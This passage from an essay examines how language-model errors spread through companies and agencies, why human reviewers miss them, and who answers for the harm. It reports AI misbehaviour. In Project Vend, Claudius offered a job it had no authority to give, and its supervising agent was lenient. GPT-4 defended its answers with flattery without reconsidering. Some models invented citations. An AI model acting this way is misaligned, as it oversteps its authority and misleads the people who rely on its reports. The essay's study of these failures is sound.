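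Some of the errors a test counts may be reasonable differences of opinion. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) points out that two sound financial models of the same company can assume different revenue growth or discount rates (the rates analysts use to convert future money into today's value). A benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark a defensible forecast as wrong, though an agent that misreads the question has still made an error.

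Narrow questions are easier to check automatically. *FormaFin* used a small model to turn each clause into a formula, then compared the formula's result with the other models' answers. This caught 95.6% of a leading commercial model's errors but also flagged about 5% of correct answers. This kind of check can't determine which growth rate a company should assume for next year.

An invented example shows how one misreading can spread. A maker of garden tools has annual sales of £40 million, a fifth of them online. The sales team reports that online sales grew by 15% and other sales were flat. A model summarises this as "sales grew by 15%".

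An analyst who has read only the summary applies 15% to the whole company and forecasts sales of £46 million next year. If she had applied it to online sales alone, she would have forecast £41.2 million. The finance director always sets the wage budget at 25% of forecast sales, so he allows £11.5 million, £1.2 million more than the correct forecast would support. Department heads use the extra money to hire 24 people at £50,000 each.

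By this point nobody is looking at the incorrect sentence in the summary. The budget contains no claim about online sales, and every formula works, so an auditor who rechecked the arithmetic would not find the error. Changing one line would have fixed it while it was still in the summary, but once the company has hired people, correcting it means letting some of them go or finding £1.2 million elsewhere. The person most likely to notice is whoever compares actual sales with the forecast a few months into the year, and she may well attribute the difference to the weather.

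### Programs that act before anyone reads the output

Each person in that chain had a chance to question the figure. An agent that can buy goods, pay refunds, send emails or edit records removes that chance. In the formula for expected loss, the detection rate before the action falls to zero, and every error escapes. The loss then depends on how long the errors continue:

actions per day × error rate × days until someone notices × average harm.

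The harm from an error also depends on the kind of action. A company can sometimes return a mistaken purchase, but it cannot unsend an email, and a promise to a customer may bind it, as happened to Air Canada when its chatbot misstated a fare rule. A wrong entry in a customer's record may do the most damage, because other staff and programs will rely on it. If the agent mistakenly lowers a customer's credit limit, she may find out only when a supplier refuses her order. If the system keeps no history, nobody can see what the limit used to be.

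Actions also build on each other. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated company's finances over a long period. The company survived to the end in only 16% of the trials, and five of the models failed every time. Two experienced finance professionals did far better in the same simulation. The researchers concluded that the models could handle the individual analyses but allocated money badly over time. However, two people are a very small comparison group, and stronger models have appeared since the study came out in March.

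### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company let its Claude model run a real shop. The shop was little more than a fridge in a San Francisco lunchroom and sold snacks and odd items to Anthropic's staff. The model, nicknamed Claudius, found products, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost money in its first months. Staff talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", although the model had been good at finding suppliers of unusual goods.

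In the next phase, Anthropic used newer models, changed the instructions and gave Claudius better tools. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and customers could pay before Claudius ordered. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened in New York and London. Anthropic thought one of the most effective changes was making the model follow a procedure that required it to research the price and delivery date before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

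Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up the revenue entirely. A company that tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was solved. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

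In the clearest example, an employee proposed a contract that would fix the price of a large January delivery of onions in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts. Claudius also offered a member of staff a security job at $10 an hour, although this was below California's minimum wage and it had no authority to hire anyone.

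Anthropic changed many things at once, so it is unclear how much each change helped. Claudius also had to ask a human before paying for stock, and staff repeatedly undid its mistakes. Some of the improvement came because customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over a version of the shop for a further test, they still found ways to get things free.

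A shopping agent working for a customer could try hundreds of arguments for a refund at almost no cost and reuse whichever one worked. Such agents also expose the customer to the same errors that companies face. For example, an agent that misreads a date may buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, through no fault of the airline.

### When the gains outweigh the errors

For small, reversible decisions, letting a program act without human review can be cheaper, even if it makes more mistakes than a person. Suppose an agent handles 400 refund requests a day and wrongly pays 1% of them, at £30 each. The errors cost £120 a day. Having an employee on £20 an hour spend two minutes checking each request would cost about £267 a day, more than twice as much as the errors the checks could prevent.

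With refunds of £500, the same error rate would cost £2,000 a day, and a check that caught 80% of the errors would save £1,600 and still cost £267. A company could therefore let the agent pay small refunds and send large ones to a person. This calculation leaves out wrongly refused refunds, which cost the company nothing at first because the customer bears the loss.

Models can also do well at decisions that depend on a lot of data. In an experiment with a simulated car industry, reported in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), AI beat human participants on profit and market share but performed badly when unpredictable events occurred. That supports using a model to regularly adjust prices or product features, with a person ready to take over when conditions change suddenly. The stronger Kenyan owners may have gained 15%, which is further evidence that advice can help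 when the recipient is good at rejecting most of it.

Competition is another reason for companies to adopt models. If rivals use them to answer customers at half the cost, a company that refuses may have to charge more. This argument is persuasive for routine work, where a company saves money even if its rivals do too, but it is weaker for strategy. If every company in a market follows a model's advice to offer something distinctive instead of competing on price, none of them will gain much of an advantage. The best opportunity may then be to sell a cheap, standard product.

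### Why company errors stay hidden

Outsiders caught Deloitte's false citations because they could read the report. Few companies publish the papers behind their decisions, and freedom-of-information laws generally do not apply to companies. Only a few people see a bad forecast in a board paper, and they all work for the company or owe it confidentiality.

Managers may not recognise a model's error even when they see its effects. The garden-tool maker would know that it had missed its sales target, but missed targets are common and have many possible causes. If someone did trace the loss to a summary, the company could usually keep quiet without consequence, whereas disclosing the error could worry investors and invite claims from customers.

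Surveys cannot make up for the missing disclosures. For example, BetterUp and Stanford's estimate of what poor AI-generated work costs employers depends on workers' recollection of the time they lost. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* notes that nobody knows how accurate those recollections are. It also describes the argument of the researchers Holweg and Davenport that unreliable AI output gradually corrupts the information a company uses for later decisions. This happens in the garden-tool example, but no controlled study has yet tested whether it happens across whole organisations.

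Lawsuits can force companies to reveal more, but this also gives executives a reason to leave fewer records. The law firm Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns, in light of the Krafton case, that an executive's chats with an AI tool may lack the legal protection given to conversations with a lawyer, and that the other side may obtain them as evidence. ChatGPT's plan for Krafton had included logging all communications, but Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the relevant chats, including the one about cancelling the payment. The court knew what ChatGPT had answered because he had complained about it to a colleague. Will had left damages for a later stage, and because of the settlement, the public may never learn how much the plan cost.

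## Why human reviewers miss errors

Organisations that use language models usually say that a person will check the output, as did the US Department of Transportation and the engineer who sorted veterans' contracts. In experiments, however, people often accept wrong output even when they know enough to spot the mistake.

Automation bias takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A person makes a commission error when she acts on a wrong suggestion despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error when she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Suppose a model recommends refusing a benefit because the claimant earns too much. An official makes a commission error if she refuses it even though the payslips in front of her show low earnings. She makes an omission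 error if the model's summary leaves out the claimant's disability and she therefore never considers the extra payment the claimant would get for it.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors cases with known answers and plant mistakes in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

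Doctors given sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without planted errors, the flawed advice lowered its score by about 28 points on the other three. Only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without a model, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

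An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared performance with and without wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

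A model's advice can also do more good than harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

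Whether doctors accepted the model's advice depended strongly on whether they thought its sources supported it. In 48 cases, a doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctor kept her own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where she thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. A doctor who already found the model's answer persuasive may have been readier to see support for it. Still, the Home Office caseworkers who wanted references in their asylum summaries would face the same risk, because a reference makes a claim quicker to check but also more believable to someone who reads the source carelessly.

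### Adopting an answer without thinking it through

In three experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on reasoning questions, many of which had an obvious but wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs £1, but it costs 50p. Most participants could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

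In the first experiment, people were 25 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than without it when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors. Across all three experiments, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

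Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", and distinguish it from using a tool for one part of a task, as an accountant uses a calculator. In their third experiment, they paid people for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they were right. Wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced accuracy. The puzzles were short and had no consequences for anyone else, so an official whose name goes on a decision may take more care. But the trial in Pakistan found a similar effect among professionals doing something close to their normal work.

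### What makes errors easy to miss

A muddled paragraph by a colleague often means that she has not understood the subject, so readers learn to slow down when the writing is poor. A language model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, so its readers do not get that warning. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency increases automation bias but notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

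Checking can also take as long as doing the work, as when an official looks for gaps in an asylum summary. People defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Deferring is partly a sensible response to limited time, but it means the claims that are hardest to check get the least checking.

People are less likely to notice an error when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of their targets when the targets appeared less often. In one experiment, they missed more than half when only 10% of the images contained a target. They also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that they had come to expect no target and needed stronger evidence before reporting one.

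Adding reviewers may not help if they all have the same bias. Suppose each of three reviewers independently misses 55% of errors and the majority decides. The group will then miss about 57%, slightly more than one reviewer alone. If any one of them could stop a document, the group would miss about 17% but raise more false alarms.

Time pressure makes all of this worse. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a time limit made participants less accurate, but the effect was smaller when the chatbot gave right answers. Staff facing a deadline therefore have good reason to consult a model, but also the least time to check its answers.

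Reviewers can lose the expertise that checking requires, or never develop it. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI during endoscopies became worse at the procedure without it. A manager who has written fifty briefings knows where they tend to go wrong, but a recruit who has only edited a model's briefings may never learn this, and in ten years she may be approving them.

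Finally, a reviewer who spots an error may lack the power to correct it, as when two DOGE officials rejected the objections of the acting head of the National Endowment for the Humanities. Even a reviewer who has that power will, when busy, let some doubtful cases through if approving a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation.

### When a reviewer challenges the model

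People often check a model's answer by asking the model to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it, first with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, praised their reasoning and assured them it had been thorough, but kept the same conclusion. This is compatible with research showing that models agree with their users, because a model can concede a user's point in one sentence and repeat its recommendation in the next.

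Stephen Downes, a blogger, objects that the study tested a 2023 model, GPT-4, and that its business case may have had no correct answer. If so, GPT-4 was not wrong to defend its choice, and a good human analyst might have done the same. The study is therefore weak evidence about how today's models behave. It still illustrates why a model's defence of its own answer is poor evidence, since any statistics the model adds come from the same source as the original claim and may be just as wrong. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

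### Overseers who have their own biases

Reviewers may also fail to correct a system because they share its preferences or serve the same employer. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people would correct a discriminatory system. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

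A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" program that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate. Both were conventional prediction programs, not language models.

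The professionals followed both programs equally often, in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Someone choosing between two applicants by coin toss would agree with a recommendation about half the time, so this rate does not show blind obedience. But the warning did not make people more sceptical of the discriminatory program, and their oversight did not prevent it from causing discrimination. The fair program reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, so human reviewers could bring back a bias that the designers had removed.

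In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A reviewer may therefore notice a discriminatory recommendation and still accept it because she thinks her employer would want her to.

### People and models together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 comparisons from such experiments, mostly involving older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

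In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* found the same pattern. With AI, the average person did as well as someone at about the 70th percentile of people working alone. But the average combination performed at about the 36th percentile of the better of the two, human or AI, working alone. (These percentiles convert the published effect sizes of 0.53 and −0.35 by assuming bell-shaped scores.) The combination's shortfall was somewhat larger than in 2024, when the effect size was −0.23.

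Only 171 of the comparisons measured the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human audits. An office choosing how to organise its work may not know in advance whether the person or the model would do better alone.

Human reviewers can make a good model's results worse by also rejecting correct output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, reviewers checking 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, would catch about four errors and object to 99 correct answers. If they replaced every answer they objected to with their own, they would have to be right nearly every time to avoid adding more errors than they fixed.

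Combinations of people and models did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense because a person who interviews the claimant while a model checks the dates adds information that someone rereading the model's conclusion often would not.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green thinks that results like these undermine policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight required of them, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them.

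The second flaw follows from the first. Suppose an agency wants to detect benefit fraud with a program that wrongly flags one honest claimant in ten, and critics object. The agency promises that an official will have to approve every flag, which weakens the objection because she is supposed to catch the mistakes. If she catches few of them, honest claimants are in almost as much danger as before, but the agency can now answer its critics. Green calls this a false sense of security.

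He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public would then examine the plan and have to approve it before the agency could adopt it.

The experiments only partly support Green's first claim. Chanda's doctors kept most of their right answers when the model was wrong, so the claim that people cannot oversee a model is too strong. Human review can also do more than catch errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. For example, a claimant whose circumstances fit no category may need someone who will listen to her.

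His second claim is harder to test. If the agency would use the program either way, a reviewer who catches only 30% of errors is better than no reviewer. But if the agency got permission only because it promised human review, there would have been no program without that promise, and the poor review made claimants worse off. An experiment on reviewers cannot show which is true, because that depends on what politicians and courts would have allowed without the promise. In both cases, it is reasonable to ask an agency for evidence that its reviewers catch errors, as Green proposes.

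### Conditions under which review works

Defenders of human review can reply that it fails mainly when organisations do it badly. On this view a reviewer needs time, independent information, training, the authority to refuse, and a chance to study the case before seeing the model's answer. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Giving reviewers independent information about the reliability of a model's output has some of the best support as a way to help them catch errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors used ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of its six recommendations. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in tests, and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's reliability based on the judgments of three other models.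 These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic-light ratings from that of the general accuracy figure. But a warning about a particular case shows reviewers where to spend their time, unlike general advice to be careful.

The way a model presents its reasoning also affects whether reviewers catch its errors. A 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, summarised in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, found that radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Step-by-step reasoning gives a reviewer several places to find a mistake.

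Training in how AI works did not protect the doctors in Pakistan, but the study had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without it. Knowledge of the subject seems to help more. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the novices but still accepted many. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with only about 20 trainee doctors, those further along in their training were also much less prone to automation bias. A researcher quoted in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* suggests periodically taking AI away from staff to preserve this kind of knowledge.

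Reviewers need time to catch errors, but time alone is not enough. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores.

Studying the case first gives a reviewer her own answer to compare with the model's. The doctors in Chanda's study did this, and when they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time. But nobody tested the same doctors with the order reversed. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with AI in either order than with conventional resources, so the benefit of studying the case before seeing the model's answer remains plausible but unproven.

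Authority is the least tested of the five. None of these trials compared reviewers who could stop a decision with reviewers who could only comment on it.

Doctors may also behave differently at work than in an experiment full of planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers found no systematic difference between the specialists' notes on these patients and on others. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the model's assessments, but it doesn't show how many of the model's errors they would have caught.

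### Why a better model can make review worse

Reviewers catch a smaller share of subtle errors than of obvious ones, and subtle errors are the kind that better models tend to leave. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of the planted ratings that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off.

People may also put in less effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that workers with a very good AI system have less reason to stay alert. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Recruiters whose AI was right only 75% of the time were more critical and improved with practice.

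If the number of outputs stays the same, fewer errors get past reviewers as long as the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the share of errors they miss grows. The table applies this to an invented benefits office that sends 10,000 letters a year.

| Situation | Letters | Error rate | Share caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10,000 | 4% | 75% | 100 |
| Half the error rate, reviewers slightly less alert | 10,000 | 2% | 60% | 80 |
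| Half the error rate, reviewers much less alert | 10,000 | 2% | 40% | 120 |
| A fifth of the error rate, no review at all | 10,000 | 0.8% | 0% | 80 |
| Half the error rate, three times the letters | 30,000 | 2% | 75% | 150 |

If the new model makes half as many errors, the same number will get through as before when reviewers catch 50% of them. Reviewers previously missed a quarter of the errors, so if the new model makes less than a quarter as many, fewer will get through even if nobody reads the letters.

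Large improvements can therefore outweigh a big drop in vigilance. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge pairs of faces, most of which face recognition software had wrongly matched. The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches at looser security settings and 21% at settings about 100 times stricter, where the faces in the remaining false matches looked more alike.

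If the software makes a million comparisons between different people, a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers would miss about 85 of them. A rate of 1 in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers would miss about two, or 21%. Three-quarters of the pairs each volunteer saw were mismatches, so the experiment tested subtle errors but not rare ones. A border guard who saw one false match a month would probably miss more than 21%, but even missing all ten would be far fewer than the 85 missed at the higher false-match rate.

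The danger is greater when the improvement is modest or the organisation uses it to do more work. The last row of the table follows an example in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), in which AI triples the number of applications to a government agency while better screening halves its error rate. The agency still approves 50% more harmful applications.

Reviewers can also respond sensibly to a better model and still let just as many errors through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who keeps checking until another minute would cost more time than it is likely to save. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Checking stops being worthwhile once the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error falls to

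5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%.

The worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes if 10% of the model's drafts contain an error, but for less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. The better model saves her more than 11 minutes per draft, but the share of drafts that go out with an error doesn't fall until the model's error rate drops below 0.85%.

The worker in this example knows the language model's error rate, but real reviewers usually have to guess it. If she believes a language model with a 10% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time, she will check for less than a minute, and about 8.5% of her drafts will go out with an error. A manager who looks only at hours worked will see a big improvement. Lijo tested the checking model's predictions only on AI reviewers, so the model explains how escaped errors could stay level but is not evidence that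 they do with human reviewers.

Employers could pay reviewers to stay alert, but this also gets more expensive as models improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the pay needed to keep reviewers careful. When errors are rare, a careless reviewer is almost always right, so she earns a bonus for accuracy almost as often as a careful one. A company may then rationally stop paying for review and accept an occasional failure, or even choose a less reliable model that keeps its staff engaged. Bastani and Cachon favour models that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If a model is reliable on addresses and payment dates but poor at judging exceptions to a rule, reviewers can skip the addresses and dates and concentrate on the exceptions.

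## Who answers for an error

When a reviewer misses an error in a letter, her employer may blame her, the manager who chose the model or the company that built it. The recipient wants to know why the decision went against her, and wants someone to change it or repay her. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is to blame for what a learning machine does. Courts have mostly avoided that question by treating a model's output as the act of the organisation that used it, but their remedies reach only some of the people harmed.

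### Whether anyone is to blame

Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this does not work for machines that learn, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator may be able to predict their behaviour, even in principle. He thought it wrong to hold people responsible for what they could not foresee. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

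Language models fit only part of this description. Home Office officials could not have predicted which asylum summaries would be faulty, but after the pilot they knew that about 9% were, and someone who knows how often a tool fails can decide whether and how to use it. A bus company cannot predict which of its buses will have a brake failure, but people rightly blame it if it skips inspections. Matthias's argument is strongest for kinds of error that nobody could have anticipated, and invented citations have been a known problem for years.

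In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described another difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for it. Suppose a benefits office wrongly stops a claimant's payments. A developer trained the model, a contractor connected it to the case files, a manager wrote the instructions without defining "income", and an official approved the letter after 40 seconds. Each of them had a little control, unlike in the cases Matthias feared, where nobody has any, and each can blame the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when it fails.

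In practice, blame often falls on the last person to handle the case. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but in an automated system the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish drew partly on air crashes in which pilots suddenly had to take over from an autopilot. An official who approves hundreds of model-written letters a day is in a similar position. The acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), whose name DOGE put on its cancellation letters, had even less control.

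Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. They argue that the people who chose the model, wrote the question and signed the result could each have checked or refused. US courts apply this reasoning to lawyers, who by signing a brief certify that they have made reasonable inquiries. In 2023, a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He didn't need to know why the model had invented them. Judge McMahon reasoned similarly when she refused to let the government blame ChatGPT for the labels on NEH grants.

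The argument that whoever signs a document should answer for its errors is persuasive when the signer had the time and authority to check it. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes. An official with 300 files and a daily target cannot check them all, so her signature shows only that she was the last to handle a file, and not that she controlled the decision. The manager who set the target is still responsible, but a rule that holds only the signer responsible does not cover him.

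The disagreement narrows if we separate the duty to explain a decision, blame for it, and the duty to compensate for it. Many legal systems make employers pay for harm caused by their employees' carelessness at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong. An agency may have to explain a decision that was sound. So even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for an unpredictable error, the claimant can still be entitled to an explanation and compensation. She faces an accountability gap when she cannot make any person or body explain a harmful decision or put it right.

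### The duty to give reasons

US law imposes a strong version of the duty to explain on federal agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge asks whether the agency considered the important parts of the problem, whether its explanation fits the evidence and, if it changed its policy, whether it acknowledged the change and gave good reasons. She doesn't ask whether she would have made the same choice. She normally bases her decision on the full administrative record, and she considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, not those its lawyers thought of later.

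This test does not require a theory of machine responsibility. If an agency relies on a study that does not exist, its reasoning has a gap, whether a model or an analyst invented the study. But the Act does not provide for damages, and an agency that loses can often make the same decision again with better reasons.

### Hennepin County v. HHS

A dispute over sex education shows what this duty can and cannot do for people harmed by a badly sourced policy. Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest to testing new ideas.

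On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting grant applications on new terms. Applicants would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body functions when healthy, and avoid "normalizing" sex among minors. Three days later HHS cancelled most of the existing grants. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports that it cancelled 53 out of 67, worth nearly $70 million, with two years still to run.

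Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state and two non-profit groups sued. In a sworn declaration filed with their motion, the plaintiffs said that five of the seven articles cited in the notices could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up. The other three were not in the journals named, but their titles resembled those of articles in other journals. Five in seven is a far higher share of faulty citations than in South Africa's draft AI policy.

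Judge Christopher Cooper quoted these figures in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) of 19 August. He wrote that some of the studies appeared not to exist, or not to support the claims they were cited for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He made no finding on how the citations arose, so the use of a model is an inference. The headline of HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) overstates his opinion by crediting him with finding that HHS used fake sources. He also did not spare the grants that HHS had already cancelled.

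The false citations were a small part of the case. Cooper thought the policy was probably unlawful for three broader reasons. First, HHS had left key terms undefined, so Hennepin County could only guess why it had lost its grant. Second, several requirements contradicted the evidence, and the citations came up under this point. Third, HHS had changed its position without properly acknowledging or explaining the change.

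HHS would probably have lost even if its references had been accurate. It had written of a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, and it did not dispute the plaintiffs' evidence that no existing programme both centred on the subject and met its other new terms. If no such programme exists, none can have been proved effective, as the law requires for most of the money. The citations made the notices look better supported than they were, and checking them showed how little evidence HHS had offered.

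At the hearing, a government lawyer tried to soften the policy by saying that not all teaching had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought this might be sensible but refused to rely on it because the lawyer, not the agency, had proposed it. By the same logic, an agency that learns in court that the studies it cited are fake should not be able to save its decision by replacing them with real ones, the way Deloitte replaced its footnotes.

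In a preliminary ruling, Cooper barred HHS from applying the new policy while the case continues. He ruled without the full administrative record and warned that his conclusions might change.

He did not restore the cancelled grants, because he was unsure he had the power to. The Tucker Act sends claims based on government contracts to a different court, the Court of Federal Claims, and Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 treated some grants as contracts. A district judge may therefore be able to block an unlawful policy but not revive the grants an agency cancelled under it.

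Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' agreements were not contracts, because their main purpose was to serve the public, not to buy something for the government. The government replied that it had received a free licence to use the grantees' materials in return. If the plaintiffs are right, the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear their claims either, so sending the case there would leave them without a court.

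Cooper left this question open, partly because an appeals court seemed likely to address it soon. He also worried that the government might never recover any money he wrongly ordered it to pay. One of the non-profits held no grant, so the contract problem might not have applied to it, but it did not face the irreparable harm needed for an emergency order. The three plaintiffs with agreements did face such harm.

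NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that HHS had spent only about $500,000 of the $101 million by late September, and that a non-profit that taught in 21 Montana counties expected to lay off staff because of the delay. On September 30, HHS awarded the consulting firm Guidehouse a contract for adolescent services worth up to $86 million.

Hennepin County is challenging that award as well. Its lawyers allege that HHS acted out of public view and unusually quickly (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funks*). Guidehouse says that it competed for the work and was qualified to do it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Diverting $86M in Teen Pregnancy Prevention Funds* notes that public records do not establish that the money came from the cancelled grants. The county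 still had no grant two months after it persuaded a judge that the policy was probably unlawful, and it was fighting a second case.

### A reason written after the decision

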